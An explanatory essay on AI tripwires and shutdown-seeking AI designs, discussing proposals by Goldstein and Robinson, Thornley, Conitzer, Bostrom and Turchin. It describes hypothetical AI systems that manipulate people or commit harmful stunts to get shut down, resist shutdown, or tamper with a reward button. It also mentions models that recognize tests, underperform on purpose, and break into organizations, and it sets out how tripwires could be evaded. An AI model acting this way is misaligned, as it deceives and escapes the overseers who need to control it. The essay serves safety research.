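The best-known objection is that such an AI might manipulate people into shutting it down, or force them to by doing something terrible. It will prefer a frightening stunt that gets it shut down tomorrow to an honest task that takes ten days.

Goldstein and Robinson suggest responding to misbehavior with a slow shutdown. The makers immediately cut the AI's computing power to almost nothing, so that it can't do any more harm, but delay the full shutdown. If the delay is 30 days, ten days of honest work becomes a quicker way for the AI to get the shutdown it wants. This seems like a good answer as long as the harm stops when the AI slows down. But if the AI had already set up damage that would continue until it was completely off, people could still have a strong reason to shut it down sooner.

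It is surprisingly hard to avoid the whole problem by designing an AI that doesn't care whether people shut it down. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so. One difficulty is that if an agent is exactly indifferent between stopping now and continuing, even a small bonus for continuing gives it a reason to resist. Goldstein and Robinson accept that their AI will have a preference about being shut down, and try to make it the less dangerous one.

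#### The goal has to be right first

The larger problem is making sure the AI has the shutdown goal at all. Goldstein and Robinson would train it by giving it a large reward whenever it pressed a shutdown button. They acknowledge that the AI might learn to care about pressing the button instead of shutting down, and then disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it. In a footnote, they concede that their proposal doesn't really help with the treacherous turn or with an AI whose goals change spontaneously.

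That footnote matters for the argument about backups because an AI that never presses the button may be too weak to reach it, or may be strong enough but want something else. People can't tell which from the button alone. The tripwire works only if motivation selection has already succeeded, so it doesn't refute Bostrom's conclusion. But it does suggest that the first goal people give an advanced AI could be much simpler than human flourishing, which would be progress if training could instill that goal reliably.

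Conitzer works out what it would take to prove that the design is safe. He describes an AI's abilities as a list of numbers, one for each ability, and makes four assumptions about every dangerous list:

- Some lower level of ability is already enough to reach the button.
- The project tries out an AI between that level and the dangerous one before it builds anything stronger.
- That AI immediately presses the button.
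- People then stop building stronger AI.

If all four assumptions hold, nobody ever builds a dangerous AI, because a weaker one will have shut itself down first and people will have heeded the warning. The proof is short, but Conitzer acknowledges that its assumptions are strong. If each independently had a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only about 66 percent.

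Most of the difficulties with ordinary tripwires also appear in these assumptions. The design works only if the designers anticipate every dangerous ability, progress doesn't come in large jumps, and people stop when they get the warning. Conitzer worries that they would instead keep strengthening the inner sandbox to get more work out of the AI. Even a well-built version could cause trouble if the AI failed to reach the button for years. People might come to depend on the AI for their survival before it found a way to shut itself down.

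Conitzer concludes that the technique may be one tool among others and should not give anyone false confidence. Bostrom might have agreed, even though the AI he considered, unlike Conitzer's, might not cooperate with the tripwire.

### Today's systems

Bostrom's doubt about tripwires concerns a full superintelligence, which today's AI models are not by his definition. His more favorable judgment, that tripwires can protect a project during development, does apply to current models, so it is a mistake to cite him as showing that tripwires are useless for them.

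Two of the four claims behind the verdict don't depend on superintelligence, though. However intelligent the AI is, an alarm protects people only if they respond well to it, and stopping a flawed model doesn't repair it. The first two claims apply to current models in a weaker form. Some models can recognize tests or underperform on purpose, which is enough to evade certain tripwires. But the Claude models that broke into real organizations did so through an open internet connection, which a simple network detector would have caught. Against systems like these, a well-placed tripwire can do more than Bostrom's word "temporary" might suggest.

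Developers can also test a tripwire on models with planted faults, which gives them some of the assurance that Bostrom thought nobody could have about a superintelligence. The results may not hold for the next model, so developers have to repeat the tests.

Even so, current practice usually treats tripwires as one part of a larger plan. Crossing a threshold in Karnofsky's paper for the Carnegie Endowment is supposed to trigger other protections, and the safety comes from those protections. He left out dangers that are easy to guard against, because those don't need an elaborate commitment.

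The distinction between development and operation is less clear for today's systems. Bostrom imagined a project that builds an AI and then uses it, so a safeguard for the development phase has a natural end. A company today sells one model while using it to help build the next, so development never really ends, and millions of people use the product in the meantime.

This makes Turchin's advice to use powerful AI rarely almost impossible to follow. If people use a model a million times a day and the company wants a 90 percent chance of getting through a year without a catastrophic error, the chance of such an error in any one use must be below about 1 in 3.5 billion. Most uses are too trivial to cause a catastrophe, but a safeguard good enough for 1,000 careful experiments could still be much too weak for a popular product.

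Turchin thinks containment could work for an AI about as capable as ten people working together, a figure he calls an intuitive bet, and that it would be unsafe beyond a thousand people. How to apply this scale is unclear when a company runs thousands of copies of the same model at once, because each copy might be well below the limit while the group is far above it. Turchin says his kind of containment works for a single program on one computer but not for a swarm.
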